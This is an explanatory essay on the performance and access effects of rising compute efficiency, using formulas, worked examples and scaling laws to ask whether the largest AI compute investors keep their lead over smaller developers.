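# The performance effect: why large compute investors keep producing the most capable AI models

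## What the performance effect is and where the idea came from

The performance effect is the increase over time in the quality of the AI model that a fixed sum of money can produce. This happens because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. The same trends also produce the access effect, in which more people can afford to build a model of a given quality because it costs less each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) took both terms from an earlier paper about data and applied them to computing power in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

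Together, the terms offer an explanation for why the biggest spenders have not obviously lost their lead if any given AI capability gets cheaper every year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) starts from the premise that a few companies still offer stronger AI than anyone else, and credits their large spending. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, mainly to growth in computing power. On that account, efficiency gains mostly make weaker models cheaper.

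The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall steeply. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The lowest cost of training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $1,112.6 in 2017 to $4.6 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). (The report gives this as a factor of 223, though its prices imply about 242.) The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

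So a hobbyist in 2021 could easily afford the classifier of 2017, but not necessarily the best classifier of 2021.

### From a dollar to a capability

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about a thousand times as many. OpenAI's GPT-4 was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

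Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. For the graphics chips that do most machine learning, it doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, so $1 million bought about what $2 million had bought two years earlier. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the fall in cost at 30% a year, which is nearly the same rate.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much model performance a given number of operations yields. It rises when researchers find better network designs or training recipes. In image classification, according to one estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives a reduction of about three times a year, with great uncertainty. (Epoch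 AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

Together, these two trends raise compute efficiency, which is how much model performance a dollar of training compute yields. The ImageNet prices allow a rough check. Over four years, a doubling every two years makes chips four times better value, and a halving every nine months cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 40. The cost should therefore fall by a factor of around 160, compared with 242 in the Stanford figures. These are close for such rough estimates, and some of the difference may come from chips that compute with less precise numbers, which the two-year doubling leaves out.

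Researchers often track total progress in the inputs to training, regardless of who pays for them, by measuring effective compute. This is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a chosen base date. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives an example: if the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold in a year and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows tenfold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the start of the simulation as its base date. In that model, better algorithms make all existing chips more productive, while better chips help only those who buy them.

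A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss, which expresses the model's prediction error. The loss on a word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a 90% chance of coming next has a loss of about 0.1 on that word, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of about 0.7. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict every next word that people write. The part that more compute can remove is called the reducible loss.

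A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from compute, model size or data. Hypothetically, if each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the remaining reducible loss, a thousandfold increase removes about 27%. A developer can use small runs to predict the performance of a large one before paying for it.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, by which they mean direct measures such as loss on next-word prediction, from capabilities, the kinds of real task a model can do, such as solving a coding problem. The two are fairly loosely connected. Performance rises smoothly as compute grows, but a capability such as three-digit addition can appear over a small part of that rise. Benchmarks can measure either. ImageNet tests a classifier on exactly the task it was trained for, while MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, mostly measures how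 useful a language model is on other tasks. Two models with similar loss might therefore differ noticeably in what people can do with them.

Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. A chatbot uses some for every reply, and "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 use a lot. A developer with more chips can run more copies of a model at once, or run them faster.

Finally, some developers publish a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, gaining their capabilities without paying for the training.

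### One curve, two shifts

On a graph of model performance against spending on training compute, the curve rises because more money buys a better model. When compute efficiency improves, the whole curve shifts up and to the left, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less to reach, as shown by the shift to the left. This is the access effect. The upward shift shows the performance effect, which is that the same budget now buys a more capable model.

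If compute efficiency doubles, each dollar buys what two dollars did before. The leading company, with $100 million, can now train a model that would have cost $200 million, and a university group with $1 million can train one that would have cost $2 million. A rival with $50 million can match the leader's old $100 million model, but the leader can now train a more capable one.

Strictly, the performance effect is only the upward shift, and every developer gets it, the university group as well as the company. The claim that large compute investors (developers that spend enough on compute to try to advance the frontier) will keep their lead is a stronger one, an inference that needs more than the performance effect to support it. If all developers share the same curve, with performance rising as spending rises, whoever spends more gets higher performance both before and after the shift. The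 performance effect explains why a follower who reaches last year's best model has still not reached this year's. It does not establish whether developers share a curve, or how far apart they end up, which depends on the curve's shape.

### Data first, then compute

The idea began as an argument about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn equally well from fewer examples. The natural guess was that firms with huge datasets would lose their protection against competitors. Data was then seen as the decisive resource, and Tucker and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought it gave China an advantage in AI.

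In their simple model, performance depends on the quantity of data. More data always helps, but past some point each extra batch helps less than the one before. They then represented better data efficiency in several ways, for instance as if every actor had received the same extra quantity of data, or as if everyone's data had multiplied by the same factor. In each case the performance curve shifts left, which they called the access effect, and up, which they called the performance effect. The choice between these versions matters because adding the same quantity helps actors with little data most, while multiplying by the same factor leaves the ratios between actors unchanged. In the compute version of the argument, cheaper chips and better algorithms resemble the multiplier.

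Tucker and colleagues concluded that efficiency gains would let more firms build a given product, but that large firms might have more to gain from the better systems. A tool that raises user engagement by 5% is worth far more to a company with a very large user base. Some products also have no value below a certain performance threshold, and their example was self-driving cars. An efficiency gain that lifts only a few firms over that threshold would concentrate the market.

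Pilz and colleagues applied this to compute in their 2023 preprint, and they openly acknowledge how much they borrowed. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) then published a shorter version under the same title, without the equations, at AAAI, a large academic AI conference. Their central illustration has three kinds of actor: large compute investors, "secondary actors" such as companies that build some AI into their products, and people with very little compute, such as academics and hobbyists. At first nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As compute efficiency rises, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor can train models with capabilities well beyond X.

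The illustration assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency improvements, and that nobody can use a model that someone else trained. Both versions state these assumptions in a footnote. None of them holds in the actual industry, as the paper acknowledges. The largest developers have widened the gap by raising their spending faster than others and by keeping discoveries to themselves. OpenAI, for example, described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Open-weight releases narrow the gap because they give others a capability all at once.

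The main text has two further premises. The first is that performance has no ceiling, or at least none nearby. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and once a leader has almost nothing left to improve, followers catch up. The second is that extra performance is worth something to the developer that has it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz write only that large investors "may be able to" maintain their leads, and that it is far from clear how competition between developers will develop.

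Even without secrecy, the assumption of equal benefit may fail, because a published algorithm may help some compute budgets more than others. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish innovations that help disproportionately at high compute from those that help at every scale. Epoch AI draws a related distinction in its essay on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose V3 model matched rivals with about a tenth of their training compute. V3's main innovations should also improve much larger models, so they have a strong performance effect. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, mostly has an access effect.

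The Epoch essay also treats the performance effect as a reason to spend. Each training run can now be expected to produce a better model, which makes very large runs more attractive, so a gain that everyone shares may lead the biggest developers to raise their budgets. If so, the performance effect itself is part of the reason the assumption of constant spending fails.

### What the evidence has to settle

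Tucker and colleagues observed that better data efficiency doesn't change the ranking of developers, as long as everyone has the same algorithms and keeps the same data and other assets. The same may not hold for compute, because secret methods or engineering skill could let a smaller spender overtake a larger one. Researchers can test this with training experiments and the history of released models.

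The largest compute investors could keep producing the most capable models even if their lead became very small. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will shrink the lead in this way. If so, AI close to the frontier might spread very widely, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes.

As capabilities spread, they will reach people who mean harm. The hope is that whoever has the stronger model can use it to protect everyone else from misuse of weaker ones. Tucker and colleagues already recognized that this would vary by field. A program that finds software flaws is as useful to a company fixing its product before release as it is to an attacker. Pilz and colleagues are more doubtful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a somewhat weaker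 model.

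## The formal model: why a shared efficiency gain leaves the biggest spender ahead

The mathematics behind the claim is short. In their preprint, Pilz and colleagues start with a developer who invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a compute budget b, counted in operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test:

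p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second makes performance depend on money alone:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

The combined function f_c is compute efficiency, which rises over time. If f_c(i, t) is the performance that i dollars buy in year t, then

f_c(i, t+1) > f_c(i, t)

This inequality expresses the performance effect. It holds only if extra operations always improve performance. Otherwise, cheaper chips could allow more operations without producing a better model. Tucker and colleagues explicitly assumed the equivalent condition for data. The access effect follows from the same inequality. If the curve is continuous and has moved up everywhere, some smaller investment now reaches the old performance.

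Developers rank by spending because f_c rises with i. This result is nearly trivial, since if everyone faces the same curve and more money always buys more performance, the biggest spender must come first. The argument's substantive claims are these assumptions, especially that everyone faces the same curve.

The equations don't give the size of the gap, which depends on how performance rises with spending. Suppose one developer spends $100 million and another $1 million, and compute efficiency then rises tenfold, as if both had ten times the money. If performance goes up one point with every tenfold increase in spending, the leader is two points ahead both before and after. If performance grows with the square root of spending, the gap roughly triples. If performance is a success rate with a ceiling of 100%, the gap must eventually shrink as efficiency keeps improving. The bigger spender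 stays ahead in all three cases because performance always rises with spending. Pilz and colleagues describe their graphs as conceptual and make no empirical claim about how steep that rise is.

Real progress is also less smooth than in the equations. In the conference version, Pilz and colleagues note that algorithmic gains usually come as separate inventions, such as residual connections, a change in network design that improved image classifiers. A sudden gain doesn't change the ranking, but it can mean that developers reach a given capability level closer together in time. If one invention makes compute ten times as productive, a leader and a rival with half its budget might both pass the same level at once.

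### Three developers and two capabilities

The three kinds of developer described earlier reach Capability X in order of budget, because a model gains X when its performance passes a fixed level. Pilz and colleagues add a second capability, Y, which requires higher performance.

Suppose the three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 for a training run. At the start, a model with X would cost $4 billion to train and a model with Y $100 billion, so none of them can afford either. Compute efficiency then quadruples every year.

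| Developer | Budget | Reaches X after | Reaches Y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute investor | $1 billion | 1.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Secondary actor | $10 million | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Compute-limited actor | $100,000 | 7.6 years | 10.0 years |

The large investor has Y a year before the secondary actor has X. By the time the individual or small research group can train a model with X, both of the others have had Y for at least a year. No one spends more than they did at the start.

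The fixed level matters because many capabilities are worth little until they work fairly well. A language model trained with little compute struggles to write a coherent sentence, but with more compute it writes well enough to run a chatbot, which makes a new product possible. Pilz and colleagues call this a threshold effect. When an efficiency gain first unlocks a new capability, probably only the large investors can use it, so they face little or no competition until further gains let others in.

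How long this lasts depends on the closest rival. In the example above, a company with $500 million would reach X only six months after the leader, since efficiency doubles in that time. Pilz and colleagues point out that most thresholds are gradual. Models' ability to write coherent text improved rapidly but continuously, so a follower slightly below the leader's level may already have a product that some customers will accept.

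A single scale of performance also hides the difference between general and specialised ability. By 2023 several companies had language models that did much worse than GPT-4 on general tests but beat it in a niche such as finance or role-playing. Pilz and colleagues think that smaller companies may have to specialise because the leaders are hard to beat on general ability. Some dangerous capabilities might first appear in specialised models that need little compute, such as models that predict how a virus interacts with its host. The claim that large investors reach new capabilities first is therefore more convincing for general-purpose models than for narrow ones.

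Without rigorous testing, the first developer to reach a capability may not notice it until the public is already using the model.

### How many years behind

In the table, the secondary actor is 3.3 years behind the leader on both X and Y, and the compute-limited actor is 6.6 years behind on both. A simple formula explains these lags.

Suppose the leader reaches some level of performance when its effective compute is E. A follower with 1/R of the leader's budget, using the same chips and methods, has effective compute of E/R at that moment. If the follower's effective compute multiplies by g every year, after T years it will be (E/R) × g^T. The follower catches up to the leader's old level when this equals E, which means g^T = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

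T = ln(R) / ln(g)

For the $10 million developer, R is 100 and g is 4, so the lag is ln(100)/ln(4), or about 3.3 years. For the $100,000 developer, R is 10,000 and the lag is about 6.6 years. The formula holds only if efficiency gains multiply every budget by the same factor and g stays constant.

The follower's lag in years doesn't depend on the shape of the performance curve, because two developers with the same effective compute get the same performance whatever the curve looks like. So a follower can stay exactly 3.3 years behind while the difference between its model and the leader's becomes too small for most users to notice. The lag can also grow while the performance gap shrinks, or shrink while the performance gap grows.

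The leader's advantage in years grows with the logarithm of its budget, so at g = 4, raising that budget tenfold puts it only about 1.7 years further ahead of a given follower.

The budgets and growth rate are illustrative, but a fourfold gain each year is close to some published figures. Gundlach and colleagues use yearly gains of 1.4 times from hardware and 2.8 times from algorithms, which multiply to about 3.9. According to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the cost of training a model at a given level of capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. These estimates aren't really independent, because algorithmic efficiency doubles roughly every eight months in both. The lag is fairly sensitive to the growth rate. At g = 2, the $10 million developer would be 6.6 years behind, and at g = 10 it would be two years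 behind.

### If budgets change

The example keeps every budget constant, which is the easiest assumption to drop because g can include growth in spending. Suppose the $10 million developer triples its budget each year while efficiency rises fourfold. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and its lag falls from 3.3 years to about 1.9. When it reaches the capability the leader had at the start, it will be spending about $77 million a year, still less than a tenth of the leader's $1 billion. If it could keep tripling its budget while the leader's stayed constant, it would match the leader's budget after a little over four years and then overtake it.

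Faster spending by the leader has the opposite effect. Gundlach and colleagues take the compute used for training to have grown fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. They divide out the hardware gain of 1.4 to get spending growth of about 3.6 times a year. A follower on a constant budget gets only the shared gain of 3.9 times a year, so it needs nearly two years to cover the ground that the leader covers in one. Its lag lengthens by about eleven months every year. (This is compatible with the shrinking performance gap that Gundlach and colleagues predict.)

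If every developer triples its spending each year, the ranking and the budget ratios don't change. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget is then 1.9 years behind instead of 3.3. The lag is shorter because the annual growth factor of effective compute at the frontier has tripled, but the follower still has only a hundredth of the leader's effective compute.

In practice, the leaders' spending has grown fastest. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the large compute investors. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, perhaps twenty times as much as GPT-3. Dropping the assumption of constant investment therefore widens the lead, at least while this pattern continues. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, that requires revenue to grow quickly enough to justify the spending. So far it has, but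 if revenue growth falls short, the gap in compute between the leaders and everyone else could shrink.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a training run over more and more chips is hard engineering, and that bottlenecks can leave expensive hardware idle. A company that raises its budget tenfold without the staff to use it will get a model that performs below the curve.

### If some developers have better methods or chips

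The example also gives every developer the same f_h and f_a, but large investors can afford big research teams and often find algorithmic improvements first. When they keep these improvements secret, other developers have to wait for a leak, make the same discovery themselves or hire someone who knows about it.

Secrecy can lengthen the lag by making the leader's compute more productive or by slowing the follower's growth. If the leader has a private method that makes its compute three times as productive, the effect is the same as tripling its budget: R rises from 100 to 300, and the lag grows only from 3.3 years to 4.1. If the leaders keep all new methods to themselves, the follower's growth rate falls as well, which matters much more. With Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a follower that got cheaper chips but no better algorithms would have g = 1.4 and would take almost 14 years to make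 up a hundredfold difference in budget. With better algorithms but no better chips, g would be 2.8 and the lag about 4.5 years.

The comparison suggests that the spread of capabilities depends more on open algorithms than on open access to chips, though complete secrecy is an extreme case, since ideas do get out. CNAS reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It projected that if the controls were as effective as possible, developers limited to older chips could face roughly a tenfold cost penalty by 2027. They would still be only two to three years behind the frontier, provided that algorithmic improvements remained widely available.

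Export controls have not been very effective. CNAS (2025) reports that smuggling has given China advanced chips and eroded the American lead. Companies also differ in their legal access to chips. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips. Outsiders can rent some of these through cloud services, but Pilz and colleagues expect the companies' own teams to pay less and get them earlier. Export controls and in-house chips both widen the lead of whoever has the better hardware, while smuggling narrows it.

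Published methods can widen the lead too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites evidence that much algorithmic progress gives a larger multiplier to models trained with more compute. Pilz and colleagues also raise the possibility, in a footnote, that AI models become good enough to speed up research on chips and algorithms. The developer with the best models would then improve its own compute efficiency fastest.

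A follower with better methods can overtake the leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget comes out ahead if it uses its compute more than ten times as efficiently. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that, among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. The paper's regressions attribute most of the performance of frontier models to compute, so there is much less sign of overtaking among them, though the equations allow it.

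There is another reason to doubt a constant g, which is that followers partly live off the leader's discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this directly. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and also through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G in each period. Its total speed is therefore a + δG. If the leader stops, the gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly, because there is less and less left to copy. Catching up takes

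T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. This is longer than the lead the follower started with. The paper uses a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve, both proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. That share comes out of the model and nobody has measured it, but the mechanism is plausible. A follower that keeps pace with a moving leader may be much slower once it has to find the way itself.

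### If data runs short

The step from compute to performance, p = f_a(b), holds only if there is enough training data. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues judged that data did not yet limit general-purpose models, though they cited a forecast that developers could exhaust high-quality language data by 2026.

A data shortage that affects every company would affect the leader first, because the largest training runs need the most data. The leader's extra compute would then improve its models less, and followers would narrow the gap. But if one company owns the scarce data, it gains an advantage regardless of its compute budget, and the companies that spend the most may no longer have the most capable models. Better algorithms reduce both effects, because they often lower the amount of data a model needs as well as the compute.

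Compute can also produce data. Tucker and colleagues noted that this already happened in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and its trials generate the training examples. To the extent that developers can make useful data this way, a data shortage would again give the advantage to whoever has the most compute.

### If people can use models they didn't train

In the example, the $100,000 developer waits 7.6 years for X because it has to train the model itself. Most people who use AI never train a model. They usually use one through a product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model on its developer's servers. Some APIs also let customers partly retrain the model for their own purposes.

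These users wait only until the developer opens the service. The developer keeps control of the model and can charge for it, block some uses or cut a customer off. An API therefore lets others use the capability while the developer keeps its technical lead, and the revenue may help extend that lead. Rivals can still copy some of the capability through distillation.

Publishing the weights goes further, because the developer can't take them back or enforce rules on their use. Users need only enough hardware to run the model. Suppose the $10 million developer in the example publishes its model as soon as it reaches X, after 4.3 years. The $100,000 group gets X on the same day, 3.3 years before it could have trained such a model itself. If the large investor publishes first, both others have X after one year. For anyone who only wants to use a capability, access depends on how soon a developer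 that has it decides to release it.

This can eliminate the lag in using X, but it doesn't give other developers the leader's budget. After 3.3 years, still only the large investor can train a model with Y. Published weights may give followers something to study and build on, which could narrow the lead in training too.

Theft has a similar effect, but only for the thief. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The leader keeps its advantage over the public but loses its advantage over the thief for that model, and it may not discover the theft for some time. A state with large data centres could run many copies of the stolen model, while a small group might struggle to run it at all.

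### Why a small lead can still win the market

The lead described so far is technical, meaning who can train the better model and how much sooner. Companies also care about customers, and a company can keep its commercial lead after losing its technical one.

One route is lock-in. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which was building its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software in 2023. A customer who has arranged their work around one company's tools may not switch to another company's model, even if it is just as good. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale, or for tactics that keep smaller competitors out. These are winner-takes-all effects, in which having been ahead is enough, even if no difference in quality remains.

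In other markets, even a small remaining difference in performance is disproportionately valuable. A slightly faster algorithmic trader can take a profit that its rivals also saw. A lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's, and entertainers compete for a fixed amount of attention. Pilz and colleagues describe these as zero-sum competition because the value comes only from doing better than an opponent, though the market as a whole may still grow. Gundlach and colleagues, who predict convergence, make the same exception. They compare it to running, where a small difference in speed can decide most races. A small average difference may also be a poor guide to who wins, because an opponent can look for situations that the other side's model handles badly.

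As Tucker and colleagues point out, shared efficiency gains do not disturb a market that rewards only the best model, because they do not change how the models rank. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores best. The frontier model could win every such contract even if its advantage were almost too small to measure.

In most real competitions, the better model doesn't always win, because tests are noisy and buyers make mistakes. A model that is only slightly better might win 51 contracts out of 100, so its developer's commercial lead would shrink along with its technical lead. Lock-in is a more durable advantage because it doesn't depend on winning a new comparison each time.

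Either kind of commercial lead can feed back into the technical lead, because revenue pays for training. A company whose customers stay out of habit can keep outspending a rival whose model is nearly as good. The budget ratio R then stays high, and the rival reaches the next capability late again.

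## Does the lead shrink? The mathematics of diminishing returns

A lead in spending is worth less once there is little left to improve, as with programs that read handwritten digits. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues, so followers catch up.

A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has learned everything about a task that its training data can teach. Pilz and colleagues cite work from 2017 that found such a ceiling only in a toy experiment and suggested that most applications were still far from one. Practical ceilings can come sooner. A device that obeys a fixed list of voice commands doesn't get more useful when its model learns to recognise rarer words, and a weak language model may already catch most of the phrases that a content filter needs to catch.

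Even without a ceiling, returns might diminish quickly enough to have much the same effect. Pilz and colleagues only mention this possibility, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate it.

### A $1,000 budget against a growing one

They imagine two developers who both start with $1,000 for a training run, enough for about 10^20 operations. The follower spends $1,000 on every later run, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both train on the same kind of text and benefit from cheaper chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (a factor of 2.8 a year).

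Their loss follows the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which gives the lowest loss a developer can get from effective compute C by dividing it well between model size and data:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. The reducible loss above that level starts at 0.85 for both developers, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of what remains.

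The follower's effective compute grows by g_F = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the leader's by g_L = 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. After t years, the gap between their losses is

gap = 0.85 × (g_F^(−0.155t) − g_L^(−0.155t))

The follower's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%, so at first the leader pulls away. But 34% of a small number is eventually less than 19% of a larger one, and from then on the gap narrows. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the turning point:

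t = ln(ln g_L / ln g_F) / (0.155 × ln(g_L / g_F))

With these inputs, that is 3.3 years.

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The last row is arithmetic and can't be a forecast. In it, the leader spends roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year, and the scaling law is extended to about 10^43 operations, although researchers fitted that law before any training run had passed 10^25. But the convergence doesn't depend on impossible budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if growth in training slows or stops after five years. If only the leader's spending stops growing then, the gap in year ten is 0.06 instead of 0.09.

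The follower's lag, measured in years, keeps growing. Under the lag formula in the previous section, the follower matches the leader's year-ten model only in year nineteen. The gap in loss still shrinks because each extra year of lead adds less improvement than the one before.

### When the gap peaks

Whatever the follower's budget, the gap peaks 3.3 years after that budget was last enough to train the best model in the world. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for $1,000. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so developers with that much to spend should have been furthest behind in the early to mid-2020s. A larger budget does make the gap smaller, and for a follower with $1 million it would peak at about 0.07.

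The exponent matters much more for the date of the peak. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, has an exponent of 0.057, which moves the peak to about nine years (Gundlach and colleagues round this to ten). The peak's relative height is 24% of the reducible loss at the start, whatever the exponent.

Some evidence favors the newer law. The two laws also differ on how quickly the best model size grows with compute. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced that difference to the earlier team's use of small models and its decision not to count the parameters that represent individual words. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models of sizes similar to the earlier team's, left out the same parameters, and got close to the earlier result. Their simulation concerns model size, so it supports the newer exponent for loss only indirectly.

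### Would anyone notice the difference?

A gap of 0.20 means the leader's model assigns about 22% more probability, on average, to the word that actually comes next than the follower's model does. This advantage falls to 9% by year ten and about 1% by year twenty.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The answer in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That comes to 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year ten and 220 in year twenty. A research brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI* (2026), concludes that users will find it increasingly hard to tell the models apart. That may be true of people, who are much worse at this than an ideal observer, but even in year twenty an ideal observer would need less than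 a page of text.

Few users care about next-word prediction itself, so Gundlach and colleagues also translated loss into scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The scores follow an S-shaped curve, so the two developers are close at first, then far apart, then close again. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer.

Their curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data scored higher. That ceiling was already too low when they published. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The practical limit is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The low ceiling matters most for tasks with several steps. A model capped at 80% on each question can get five in a row right at most 33% of the time, while one that reaches 93% can do so 70% of the time.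 The true gap on long tasks could therefore be much larger than the one they calculated.

### Paying to run a model instead of training one

A person who only wants to use AI can catch up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can spend a hundred-millionth of a dollar on each token a model produces. Prices for running models have fallen quickly. On the slowest trend they found, this user can run a model nine times as large every year.

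A model nine times as large needs about nine times as much training data, so training it well takes about 81 times the compute. With better training algorithms included, the model that a user can afford to run improves as if its effective compute grew about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's newest model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation counts a little of the algorithmic progress twice. The user can soon run the best model available, which closes the gap. This result covers only access to capabilities, since somebody else still has to train that model and offer it at that price.

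Their data fit this version better than the training version. They took scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and found that the gap between the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price closed quickly.

The paper had no direct figures for training budgets, so it used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute. Only open models have published parameter counts, and distillation can make a small model much better than its size suggests. The gap looked constant or even growing, but the paper calls the data inconclusive. Its formula predicts that the gap for models with seven billion parameters will peak around 2027, but the largest observed gap came in 2023 and 2024. The prediction about training therefore depends almost entirely on the mathematics.

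### Meek and mighty metrics

The mathematics depends on measuring the lead as a difference in loss. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a 2026 sequel by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson with Alex Fogelson and Zachary Brown, shows that other reasonable measures give the opposite answer.

A metric, in their sense, is a curve that relates performance to training compute. They consider smooth curves that never fall as compute rises, since a developer whose bigger model does worse can keep the old one. A metric P is "meek" if the gap between leader and follower eventually vanishes:

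P(g_L^t × C₀) − P(g_F^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold for any starting compute C₀ and any two growth rates above 1, where g_L is the larger. If the gap doesn't vanish, the metric is "mighty".

Every metric with an upper limit, including any test scored from 0 to 100%, is meek, meaning that the difference between two developers' scores shrinks toward zero. A score that keeps rising with compute but can't pass some limit must approach a ceiling, the lowest value it never exceeds. Both developers' compute grows without end, so both scores approach that same ceiling.

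Metrics without an upper limit can go either way. Suppose performance equals log C. The leader's score rises by 2.64 a year and the follower's by 1.37, so the gap widens by 1.27 every year. Now suppose that performance equals log log C. The gap becomes

log(2.64t + log C₀) − log(1.37t + log C₀)

As t grows, the starting compute stops mattering and the gap settles at log(2.64/1.37), or about 0.66. It neither grows nor closes. This makes log log C the boundary. An unbounded metric is meek if it grows more slowly than log log C, and mighty if it grows as fast or faster. (The proof also requires that the metric's rate of growth, measured against log log C, eventually moves in only one direction.)

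Very few useful measures could fall on the meek side of that boundary, because log log C grows so slowly. When compute rises a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, log log C rises only from 3.83 to 4.09. An unbounded measure that researchers can see improving from one year to the next is probably mighty.

The reversal already appears in the table of losses. The follower's reducible loss is 1.9 times the leader's at the peak of the gap, 7.2 times in year ten and 52 times in year twenty. The difference shrinks toward zero while the ratio keeps growing, and both measures are valid. In year ten, the follower's total loss, including the irreducible 1.7, is only 5% higher than the leader's, but its reducible loss is about seven times as large.

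### The same models on different scales

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* pairs several bounded measures with unbounded ones that describe nearly the same ability. If a model answers a question with a single token and its reducible loss is L, its chance of being right is roughly e^(−L). For an answer of T tokens, all of which must be right, the chance is e^(−LT). This wrongly assumes that the tokens are independent, but it allows a comparison using the losses already worked out.

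| Follower / leader | Year 3.3 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on one step | 34% / 20% | 9.7% / 1.4% | 1.2% / 0.02% |
| Number of nines | 0.5 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 3.6 |
| Steps finished half the time | 1.7 / 3.2 | 6.8 / 49 | 56 / 2,900 |

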